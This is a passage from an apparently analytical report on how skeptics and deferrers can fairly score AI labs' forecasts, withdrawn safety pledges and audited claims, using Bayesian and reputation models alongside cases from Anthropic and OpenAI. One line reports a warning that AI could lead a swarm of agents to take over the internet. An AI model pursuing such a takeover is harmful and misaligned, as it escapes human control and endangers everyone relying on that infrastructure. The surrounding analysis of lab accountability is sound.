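These differences affect how much a miss would count. Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6 percent chance and took Anthropic to mean about 50 percent. On those figures, a miss would favor him by 0.9 bits, and a hit would favor Anthropic by 3.1 bits. If Anthropic's "could" meant only 25 percent, a miss would favor him by 0.3 bits.

Amodei's later statements put the date further off:

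| Date | Statement | Period it implies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | To spring 2027 |
| January 2026 | Within one to two years | To January 2028 |
| February 2026 | 50–50 within one to three years, 90% within ten | To February 2029 for the even chance |
| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" | To mid-2028, with a condition |

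The January estimate comes from Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, the February one from IANS's *AI may reshape global power before 2030*, and the June statement from Amodei (2026), *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A forecast of "a year or two" that Amodei renews every few months can never be proved wrong, so readers should check each version against its own deadline.

As of November 2026, the March 2025 forecast was still unresolved. Greenblatt proposed counting it as clearly failed if AI systems obviously can't carry out AI research with almost no human help by the start of July 2027. Anthropic reported no such work in September, and METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, which is far short of that standard. People also disagree about what the forecast predicted. One of jessicata's commenters took the description to mean only that AI could do tasks that would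 take a Nobel Prize winner hours or days, or perhaps weeks, and a system might pass that test but fail Greenblatt's.

Amodei's warnings can be even harder to score. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in September he said AI could, within six to twelve months, be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the internet. If no such takeover has happened by September 2027, that won't show that AI was incapable of one.

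OpenAI's goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 has a different problem, because OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the goal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said of the company's target dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", and Greenblatt found it unclear to what extent the dates were predictions. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

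The deferrer can say that interns need supervision, and the skeptic can say that an intern who needs help with most half-day tasks can't yet handle work that takes days. They can keep a shared record without settling this, because the claim, which nobody outside OpenAI has checked, is unresolved and should count for neither side.

A forecast by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, leaves much less to dispute because it gave an event, a deadline and a probability that anyone can score. He put a 60 percent probability on one of the company's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata marked the forecast false. Its Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have earned by saying 50 percent. OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, too late to change the score.

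### Promises that labs rewrite or keep in private

A lab can also change a promise before anyone can test it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause scaling whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

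The deferrer can call this a revision. The 2023 policy let Anthropic's board amend it and required the company to publish changes before acting on them. From 2024, the policy also said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. A critic would need evidence that Anthropic carried on after reaching a point where the old rule required a pause to show that it violated the policy while it was in force.

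The skeptic can reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that competition is the main reason it would. If the company can cancel the promise because of competition, the promise offered little assurance to begin with. Some people had relied on it. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that one of the most important misconceptions among Anthropic's own staff was that the company would follow this policy and so wouldn't impose large risks.

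Both are right about different predictions. Anthropic broke no promise here if the question is whether it follows its written policy while that policy is in force, but the case counts as a failure if the question is whether a safety promise that requires sacrifice will last until it is needed. A record with a separate verdict for withdrawn promises would let both sides use the same entry. The distinction also matters for Anthropic's current position. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. This promise is weaker than the one from 2023, but competition gives Anthropic less reason to withdraw it.

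Outsiders can't see whether labs are keeping some other promises. By 2024, sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' public disclosures about eight of the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

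A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, though a skeptic may read it as a broken promise. Companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in public, so a low score on weight security is weaker evidence of a breach than a low score on a commitment to publish reports. The scores are better read as the share of commitments that companies have shown they kept.

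Vague wording makes a breach even harder to establish. The companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", and any company that spends money on security has done that. Promising a specific amount doesn't solve the problem if only the lab can see its records, as with OpenAI's pledge of computing power for superalignment, its research on controlling AI smarter than people.

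### Excuses for a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described how they explained their failed forecasts. Some said the conditions they had assumed never occurred, or that an outside shock had interfered. Others said they had almost been right. Experts who had expected Soviet Communism to survive could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, and those who had expected Quebec to secede could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Still others said they were only early, or had erred on the safer side.

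Any of these excuses may be true in a given case. But Tetlock found that experts used them selectively. Those whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right, while those whose forecasts had succeeded seldom said they had almost been wrong. He had also asked some of them beforehand how much a given outcome should change their minds. Those whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than they had said they should.

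Someone defending the labs' forecasts could use most of the list. Anthropic's code did pass 90 percent, but later than forecast. McLaughlin's prize problem may have taken less than a year longer than he allowed. If OpenAI has no automated researcher by March 2028, it can say it chose to go slower. Amodei can say warning of powerful AI too early is safer than warning too late.

Skeptics also have to account for their forecasts. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research this year by much less than METR later estimated. A skeptic could point to real weaknesses that METR acknowledged in its estimate. But if he would not have raised them had the estimate matched Greenblatt's forecast, he is applying a double standard, as Tetlock's experts did.

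jessicata set a better example by marking one of her own forecasts false. She had doubted that a model would handle variations on a certain word puzzle, and she wrote that she had underestimated the progress of language models. She also scored a forecast by Gary Marcus as correct. He had said that no single system would solve more than four of a set list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. It is fair to ask whether Marcus was almost wrong. A commenter thought that one more of the tasks might be within reach of Claude Opus 4.5, but that would still have left him comfortably under his limit.

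Most of the forecasts about 2025 that she graded had overestimated AI. She noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI, so a skeptic can't treat this result as a general hit rate. According to thezvi, Marcus has since said that he doesn't think there is "a chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting certain financial projections. If Anthropic does meet them, anyone who held Amodei to "absolutely true" should hold Marcus to "a chance in hell".

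The excuse that a forecast was wrong only about timing deserves the least sympathy in AI forecasting, because skeptics and deferrers often agree that something will happen and disagree about when. But the length of a delay is useful to know. Greenblatt put the middle of Amodei's forecast at 4.5 months, and Anthropic seems to have needed 14 to 18, or three to four times as long. One case is far too few to justify multiplying all his dates by three, but with ten such cases a reader could estimate how late his forecasts usually come true, which is more helpful than knowing only that he missed.

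### What the original words settle

Many of these disputes become smaller once readers check what the speaker said. People often repeat Amodei's forecast as a promise that AI would write all code within a year, but he said "may". Anthropic's own blog post changed his "could" to "we expect". Basu wrote in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that Claude had contributed 90 percent of the company's codebase in September, which a reader could easily think includes years of older code. Each retelling was stronger than the original. A skeptic who grades the retellings will count misses for forecasts nobody made, but Anthropic is responsible for the version in its own blog post.

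Amodei's original wording largely settles whether his 90 percent forecast came true. He was speaking about jobs to a foreign policy audience, and nobody there could have taken "the code" to mean code from some teams at Anthropic. He could still have meant all code or all of Anthropic's code. The forecast was wrong by a wide margin on the first reading and, by Greenblatt's estimate of merged lines, wrong on the second too. It holds only if the count includes scripts that run once, and Greenblatt guessed that most people didn't understand Amodei that way. A fair record would list the forecast as missed in September 2025 and say that Anthropic, by its own count, reached 90 percent about a year late. That verdict would have to change if the company released its merged-code figures for that month and they showed 90 percent.

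The same approach will settle part of any dispute over the forecast of powerful AI in 2027. Anthropic published a date and a detailed description, so if AI systems still can't do most of what it described by then, readers won't need to argue about whether powerful AI has arrived. They may still argue about how confident Anthropic was, because it used both "we expect" and "could emerge" in the same month.

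If rereading settles three-fifths of the disputed claims in the example at the start of this section, the final gap between the skeptic and the deferrer falls from 25 points to 10, whichever way those verdicts go. Rereading won't remove the other 10 points, because the two can agree on the facts and still disagree about how to record them. Nobody disputes what Anthropic wrote about pausing in 2023 or that it withdrew the pledge in 2026, but the skeptic is asking whether the company's promises last, while the deferrer is asking whether it follows its rules.

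## When the lab behind the record changes

Anthropic changed a great deal between making its pause pledge in 2023 and withdrawing it in 2026. Investors valued it at around $20 billion in 2024 and around $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. The first step of the convergence argument assumes that a lab's reliability stays roughly constant while readers learn about it. If its reliability changes, part of the record no longer reflects how reliable the lab is now.

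When an old claim turns out to be true or false, that is evidence about the people who made it, the checks it went through and what the lab stood to gain from it. Any of these can change without notice.

### Letting old cases fade

Jøsang and Ismail allow for such changes with a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding a new case, the reader multiplies her totals of kept and broken claims by λ. At λ = 1 she forgets nothing, and at λ = 0 she remembers only the latest case. After n cases, the record is worth

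1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(n−1) = (1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ)

cases, which never exceeds 1/(1 − λ). With a factor of 0.9, a record can't be worth more than 10 current cases, however long it grows. With 0.98 the limit is 50.

The order of the cases now matters. Suppose a lab keeps 40 claims and breaks 10, and, as before, the skeptic starts from Beta(2, 8) and the deferrer from Beta(8, 2).

| Forgetting factor | Failures came last: skeptic, deferrer | Failures came first: skeptic, deferrer |
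|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.27, 0.57 | 0.59, 0.89 |

Forgetting also limits how close the two readers can get. In Jøsang and Ismail's formula the record fades but the prior doesn't, so the gap between the readers never falls below

6 / (10 + 1/(1 − λ))

The lasting gap between the skeptic and the deferrer is 0.30 when the factor is 0.9 and 0.10 when it is 0.98. If the lab steadily keeps 80 percent of its claims and the factor is 0.9, the skeptic will stay around 0.50 and the deferrer around 0.80 forever, which is where they stood after ten cases in the original example.

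Whether the prior should fade too depends on the reason behind it. A skeptic who distrusts any company with billions at stake can apply that reason to whatever the lab becomes, but a deferrer who trusts the lab because she admires its founders loses that reason when they leave. If both readers let their imagined cases fade at 0.9 along with the real ones, each new case removes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the gap falls to 0.10 after 17 cases, compared with 50 without forgetting. But the resulting estimate rests on only ten cases' worth of evidence and would typically be about nine points off.

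Jøsang and Ismail advise choosing the factor according to how fast the other party is likely to change, but the reader still has to judge how fast that is. Discounting by number of cases is also awkward for AI labs, because outsiders may check dozens of a lab's test scores in a year but only a couple of its promises. At two promises a year and a factor of 0.9, a promise would keep half its weight for more than three years. Discounting cases by age may make more sense. If cases lose half their weight every year, a record never counts for more than two years' cases, however long it is, so outsiders would have to resolve 25 claims of the same kind every year to bring the gap down to 0.10.

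A steady factor suits gradual turnover, but labs sometimes change suddenly. Suppose the skeptic has reached 0.70 and the deferrer 0.80 after 50 cases, and then the lab changes owners. Both think there is an even chance that the old record no longer applies, in which case they would return to their priors. The skeptic drops to 0.45 and the deferrer stays at 0.80, so the change of ownership alone widens the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.35.

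### Accurate until it matters

In the cases so far, the lab changed for reasons unrelated to its record, but a lab could also plan to build a good record and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly by rating each other and partly by making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the sale was completed.

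*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes this kind of behavior using economic models. In these models, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by what the other does. Someone who consistently provides accurate and valuable information becomes credible. Even a party with bad motives therefore benefits from being accurate, until it can gain more by using its credibility to deceive.

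Suppose an honest lab and an opportunistic one both report small matters, such as routine test scores, correctly 95 percent of the time. On large matters, such as whether a lucrative model is safe to release, the honest lab is still right 95 percent of the time, but the opportunistic one is right only 20 percent of the time. Each report on a small matter then has a likelihood ratio of 1 (95/95 if it is right, 5/5 if it is wrong), so it is no evidence of which kind of lab made it. Suppose a skeptic starts out thinking a lab is 10 percent likely to be honest, and a deferrer starts at 90 percent. However many small reports they see, the skeptic should give the lab's first large claim a 27.5 percent chance of being true, and the deferrer should give it an 87.5 percent chance.

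An opportunistic lab differs from the earlier example of a lab that takes care only with claims outsiders can check, because it may lie even when it expects exposure, as long as the gain comes first. A large claim is therefore very informative once it has been settled. A true one multiplies the odds that the lab is honest by 4.75, and a false one divides them by 16. Jøsang and Ismail sensibly suggest giving more weight to high-value transactions, but a lab makes few large claims, so there are few to weight.

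However, a skeptic who trusts a lab less because its small claims keep proving accurate is also making a mistake.

### Why reputations fade

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) examines whether a party with ordinary motives can keep up a reputation for good behavior indefinitely. Its example is a game between one long-lived player and a series of others who each play once. Here the long-lived player is a lab, which can check its claims carefully or cut corners, and the others are readers, who can rely on the claims or discount them. Each cell lists the lab's payoff first and the reader's second.

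| | Reader relies on the claim | Reader discounts it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cutting corners gets the lab one more point whatever the reader does. In a single round, the lab will therefore cut corners, the reader will discount the claim, and each will get 1 point, although both would do better if the lab were careful and the reader trusted it. Playing repeatedly helps if readers think the lab might be a committed type that is always careful, because an ordinary lab then gains by imitating that type.

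Cripps and colleagues prove that the imitation can't last if readers see only noisy signs of the lab's effort. Suppose a careful lab's claims hold 90 percent of the time and a careless lab's 70 percent. A reader who is 50 percent sure that the lab is careful drops to 25 percent after one broken claim. One who is 99.9 percent sure drops only to 99.7 percent, because she attributes the failure to bad luck. A better reputation means the lab loses less by cutting corners, so eventually it starts to. But if the lab is careless every time, about 45 claims will on average bring even the more confident reader down to 50 percent.

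Readers can't solve this by assuming that even an ordinary lab will always be careful, because they would then blame every broken claim on luck. The lab would lose no trust when its claims failed, so it would have no reason to be careful.

The theorem is about the very long run. The same literature shows that a patient player can first profit from a reputation for a long time, and the theorem can't be used to tell how far along any AI lab is. The theorem also depends on noisy monitoring. If readers could see every lapse and punished it by withdrawing their trust for good, a reputation could last forever.

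To see how much checks and penalties matter, suppose being trusted is worth 1 to a lab each quarter, and it values each quarter 5 percent less than the one before. If outsiders expose a false claim with probability q and never trust the lab again, lying costs it

q × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 19q

The table gives the smallest gain that would make a lie worthwhile.

| Chance of exposure | Readers never forgive | Readers forgive after a year |
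|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 4.75 | 0.9 |

When checks are rare and memories are short, a lab benefits from lying if the lie gains it more than about one quarter's worth of trust. A lab that knows its failures will be forgotten also has less reason to avoid them, which the Beta arithmetic leaves out. Penalties deter a lab only if it cares about the future. Even a certain and permanent penalty may not deter a lab that expects its AI to put it so far ahead in a few years that it won't need anyone's trust.

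Change can also help reputations last. Cripps and colleagues think a realistic model should keep renewing readers' uncertainty about what type of player they face, and they cite earlier models in which reputations last under that condition. The Beta reader with a factor of 0.9 shows why. Once her record has reached its full weight, each broken claim leaves her estimate five points lower than a kept one would have, no matter how long the lab has behaved well. If she forgot nothing, a broken claim after a thousand cases would lower her estimate by a tenth of a point.

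### OpenAI since 2023

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new superalignment team. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the team published its first results that December. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, OpenAI then put its co-founder John Schulman in charge of future safety work, but by August he had left for Anthropic. He said that he wanted to focus on alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders had supported it. Mynet's *Yapay zekâ şirketi OpenAI'de kriz! Yollarını ayırdı* reported that only three of the company's eleven founders remained by then.

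OpenAI could say that the promised share of computing power went to alignment research in other teams. Outsiders couldn't verify this because they can't see how the company divides its computing power. A skeptic can answer that a pledge to a team means little if the company can dissolve the team within a year. The next time a lab promises resources to a named group, even someone who defers to the labs and accepts OpenAI's explanation should ask who would hold the lab to its promise if the group's leaders left.

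In early 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. Investors have more to gain from good news than they did under the cap, but Sam Altman has been chief executive throughout.

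#### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI says an internal investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator.

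The researchers call OpenAI's reasons for firing them a pretext. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to it and had asked the company to remove that access.

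Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a press leak about its Astra model. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him. Some of those messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the messaging app but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

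No outsider has seen the evidence, so this case is unresolved. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most people outside the company who discussed it believed the researchers, as he would expect given OpenAI's record. One precedent was OpenAI's 2024 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak that he disputed. A reader can reasonably use the record to guess what happened. But if she then adds her guess to the record as another broken claim, she counts her distrust twice, as did the readers in the last section who judged disputed cases by how much they already trusted the labs.

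OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including working with outside evaluators. Thezvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is almost no evidence either way. Its refusal to explain the dismissals isn't much stronger evidence because, as he also acknowledges, a company with good reasons for them may have legal grounds for keeping those reasons private.

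Whoever is right, the dismissals may have weakened later checks. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Suppose evaluators used to catch 80 percent of a lab's false claims but now catch only half, because staff tell them less. If true claims always pass, a clean verdict used to multiply the odds that a claim was true by 5 and now only doubles them, though the lab's list of verdicts would look the same.

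OpenAI has not visibly cut its ties with METR, though Balesni feared it would. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has since reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, including private placements. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which weakens but doesn't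 remove their personal motive to push up the price. Thousands of employees also stood to become rich on paper.

Those months would have been the best time for a lab to exploit a good record. Several claims in this report date from then, including the 26 percent figure and the August statement about the pace of research.

The listing also exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Once the shares trade, investors can also sue over false statements elsewhere, such as in an interview, but they have to show intent or recklessness. The law protects a listed company's forecasts if they carry meaningful warnings, but not in the documents for an initial offering.

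The motive and the liability therefore affect different statements. In the table at the start of the report, the skeptic gave a lab without the ability in question a 45 percent chance of announcing it anyway, so after the announcement he put the chance that the lab had the ability at 33 percent. If fear of lawsuits cuts the chance of a false announcement to 15 percent for a figure in the filing, he should end at 60 percent. If the wish to impress investors raises it to 60 percent for a remark in an interview, he should end at 27 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how one event can make a company's filings more credible and its interviews less so.

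Liability adds much less credibility to warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that companies going public commonly list many risks. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A lawyer will include almost anything that investors might sue over if it were left out, so a danger's presence on the list is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes it.

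Gary Marcus and others have treated the labs' talk of slowing down as marketing before a listing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that calls for caution make the leading labs look like the safest bet. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. The filing partly supports that reply. If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, we would expect them to be strongest in the document written for investors, but thezvi found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Critics can answer that investors also read Amodei's essays, so the warnings could reach them without being prominent in the filing.

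Anthropic admitted in its November filing that it had met its research threshold. That admission is just as hard to interpret. Its lawyers may have insisted on more candor than Anthropic had shown in its August risk report. But METR had already published its own estimate, and people buying shares in an AI company are unlikely to see faster progress as bad news.

### What stays when people leave

How much of an old record to keep depends on what made the lab reliable in the first place.

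Review procedures can outlast the people who wrote them. If a lab's test scores are accurate because two people check every number and outsiders rerun the tests, a new chief scientist should make little difference to their accuracy. But procedures still depend on the people who use them. OpenAI's system for disclosing misbehavior by its models relies on employees to flag cases, and those who fear for their jobs may flag fewer. A company can also rewrite its procedures, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

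Legal duties are harder to drop, but some require little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public benefit. Many different decisions could count as balancing these. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and generally elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and thezvi's reading is that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. For now, this structure does more to preserve the founders' intentions than to limit their power, though the trust would matter more if enough of them left.

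Culture is the hardest of these to observe. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic describes its intact founding team in its prospectus as unusual in the industry, which is true at least compared with OpenAI. Anthropic also warns that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission and damage its culture. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so nearly all of them learned that culture from others.

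Readers should therefore use different forgetting factors for different kinds of claim. Benchmark scores depend mostly on procedures, so the record of claims about them can lose weight slowly. Whether a lab keeps a promise that requires sacrifice depends on its leaders and on what they would have to give up now, so that record should lose weight quickly. Promises also have the fewest resolved cases, so the skeptic and the deferrer may never have enough current ones to settle their disagreement.

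The same factor has to apply to good and bad cases, as with the links between kinds of claim. Jøsang and Ismail warn that a dishonest trader can escape a bad record by changing its name, and a lab could blame its failures on former managers while still taking credit for their successes. A skeptic makes the opposite mistake if he sets aside OpenAI's accurate scores from 2024 as the work of people who have left, but still cites Aschenbrenner's firing that year.

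### Who counts as the source

All this assumes that the record belongs to the company, but a reader could also keep one for a team, an executive or a type of document. The choice can change her estimate more than any forgetting factor. Suppose a lab has 40 resolved claims. Of 30 figures in its system cards, 29 held up, and of 10 posts by its chief executive, 4 did. The chief executive then leaves, and the successor posts a claim. A newcomer who starts from Beta(1, 1) could give it any of these probabilities:

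| Whose record the reader uses | Relevant cases | Probability that the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | 33 of 40 | 81% |
| Executive posts at this lab | 4 of 10 | 42% |
| The new chief executive's | None | 50% |

The company's record has the most cases, but most of them come from documents that were reviewed in a way an executive's post may not be. For most claims, the type of document seems the best place to start, because the checks on a system card can stay the same even when its writers change. Greenblatt starts there when he judges Anthropic.

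An executive's forecasts, however, depend on one person's judgment, so their record should follow him if he moves. The forecasts Amodei made at OpenAI are better evidence about Anthropic's next forecast than about OpenAI's. Investors also seem to have trouble separating Amodei from Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing lists his reputation among the risks to the business.

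A reader judging a promise has to find out who has the power to break it. Leike's team could not keep OpenAI's computing pledge by itself, because other people decided how much computing power the team got and whether it would continue to exist. Even if the team's record had been spotless, readers could not have learned from it what those people would decide.

People who check the labs also change jobs. METR hired Greenblatt after the Hugging Face investigation, so readers who trusted METR's verdicts partly because he criticized the labs from a separate organization now have one fewer independent critic. This doesn't weaken METR's earlier verdicts, but if he and METR agree about a lab in the future, that won't amount to two independent opinions.

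## What kind of record could bring agreement

The skeptic and the deferrer could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing how to score a claim before either knows how it turned out. Neither could yet tell which rules would favor the labs, so they would have less reason to argue over the rules.

### What to write down in advance

Each claim would go into a public log before anyone knows the outcome. An entry would give the claim with a number and a deadline, the probability the lab puts on it, the test that will decide it, and the name of the person who will apply the test. Someone other than the lab would keep the log, and nobody could delete or reword an entry. A lab that changes its mind could add a new entry, but the old one would keep its deadline.

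The record would tally results, forecasts and promises separately, and each needs slightly different details. For a result, the lab would state the model version, the software around it and the number of attempts. For a promise, the lab would state what would count as withdrawing it, but wouldn't need to give a probability.

Labs may not want to take part. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worried that criticizing Amodei's missed forecast would lead companies to avoid specific predictions, and he said he would make a special effort to praise chief executives who make them. But the log doesn't depend on the labs' cooperation, because the skeptic and the deferrer can agree on the wording of a claim themselves, send it to the lab, and allow a few weeks for corrections.

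### The code forecast, rewritten

Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of "the code", which people read in at least four ways, could have gone into the log like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI models write at least 90% of new code at Anthropic, across the whole company |
| Date logged | March 2025 |
| Period tested | September 2025 |
| Probability | 65% |
| What counts | Lines merged into shared code bases, including tests and tools that nobody would have written by hand |
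| What doesn't count | Scripts never merged, code that models produce during their own training, synthetic data |
| Edited lines | Human-written if a person changed them before merging |
| Judge | A named outsider with access to the merge records |
| If Anthropic withholds the records | Marked "withheld" and counted separately |

Most of the counting rules come from the test Greenblatt wrote when he graded the forecast, after its deadline had passed. The 65 percent is also his interpretation, because Amodei gave no probability. Greenblatt's test has no rule for lines that a person edits, and without one the two readers could have argued about those lines instead.

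If Greenblatt's estimate of about 50 percent of merged lines is right, the forecast missed, with a Brier score of 0.42. A rival who had given it a 25 percent chance would have scored 0.06. Amodei could still have pointed out that some teams had reached 90 percent, but that would not have changed the result.

A skeptic might object that the share of code is a poor measure of progress, and Greenblatt agrees. He would rather see labs forecast, three to twelve months ahead, which software tasks AI will do by itself or how much it will speed up engineers. This objection is a good reason to log other kinds of claims, but it doesn't change how this one should be graded.

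### Drawing claims at random

Outsiders can't check every claim, but they can get a representative sample by drawing claims at random.

Suppose a lab publishes 300 results in a year, and outsiders draw 60 by lot and check them all. If a share f of the results are false, the chance that one draw turns up a true result is 1 − f. The chance that n draws turn up no failure is about (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean audit, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for f:

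(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

f ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 60 draws it gives 5 percent, close to the exact 4.9 percent. The outsiders can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 percent, meaning that a lab with a higher rate would pass the audit less than one time in 20. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to just under 8 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 draws with no failures, from a much longer list.

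This limit differs from the estimate each reader should hold. With the Beta priors used throughout, 60 kept claims would raise the share of claims the skeptic expects to be kept to 0.89, and the deferrer's to 0.97. The skeptic still expects 11 percent of claims to fail because he also counts the eight imagined failures he started with. Any 60 kept claims would have moved the two readers this far, but a random draw lets both apply their estimates to all 300 results, including the 240 that nobody checked. They can do this even though many of the results came from the same few releases, which matters only if they want to predict next year's results.

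The derivation fails if the lab chooses which claims to check, because it assumes that every claim is equally likely to be checked. Suppose 90 of the 300 results are false. A random audit of 60 would come out clean less than once in a billion times. If the lab picks the 60 from its 210 true results, the audit will come out clean every time. The same would happen if 240 of the 300 were false, so a clean audit of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 1.

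The lab can also undermine a random audit by refusing to open the records for a sampled claim. The safe rule is to count each refusal as a failure. If the lab refuses for six of 60 sampled claims and the other 54 hold, the outsiders can say only that the failure rate is below about 19 percent.

### Agreeing on what a verdict would show

Even a perfect audit won't bring the readers together if they disagree about what it shows. They can find out beforehand by writing down how likely they think each outcome is if the lab is reliable and if it isn't. Suppose embedded evaluators are about to check Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 percent of its research. The two readers might write down these numbers:

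| Evaluators' finding | Chance if Anthropic's internal figures are reliable (both readers) | Chance if not: deferrer | Chance if not: skeptic | Deferrer's likelihood ratio | Skeptic's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure is right | 70% | 14% | 65% | 5 | 1.08 |
| Figure is too high | 5% | 50% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No clear verdict | 25% | 36% | 25% | 0.7 | 1 |

If the skeptic starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the figures are reliable, he needs 30 confirmed figures to reach even odds. With the deferrer's ratio, he would need two. They agree about what would happen at a reliable lab, but the skeptic doubts that the evaluators would catch an unreliable one.

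More confirmed figures can't settle that question, because evaluators who miss errors would also confirm the figures. The readers have to argue about the evaluators instead, such as whether they can pull raw records or question staff in private. They could also propose planting ten wrong figures in a set of records to see how many the evaluators find. If the evaluators find eight, the skeptic can hardly keep thinking that an unreliable lab would pass 65 percent of the time.

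The table also helps readers spot the common mistake of counting only the findings that favor their own view. The chances in each column must add up to 100 percent, so if one finding would lower a reader's trust, another must be able to raise it. A skeptic therefore can't say that a bad verdict would prove him right and that no other verdict would show anything, and a deferrer can't treat a confirmation as reassuring and everything else as bad luck.

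### Laws and tools that already exist

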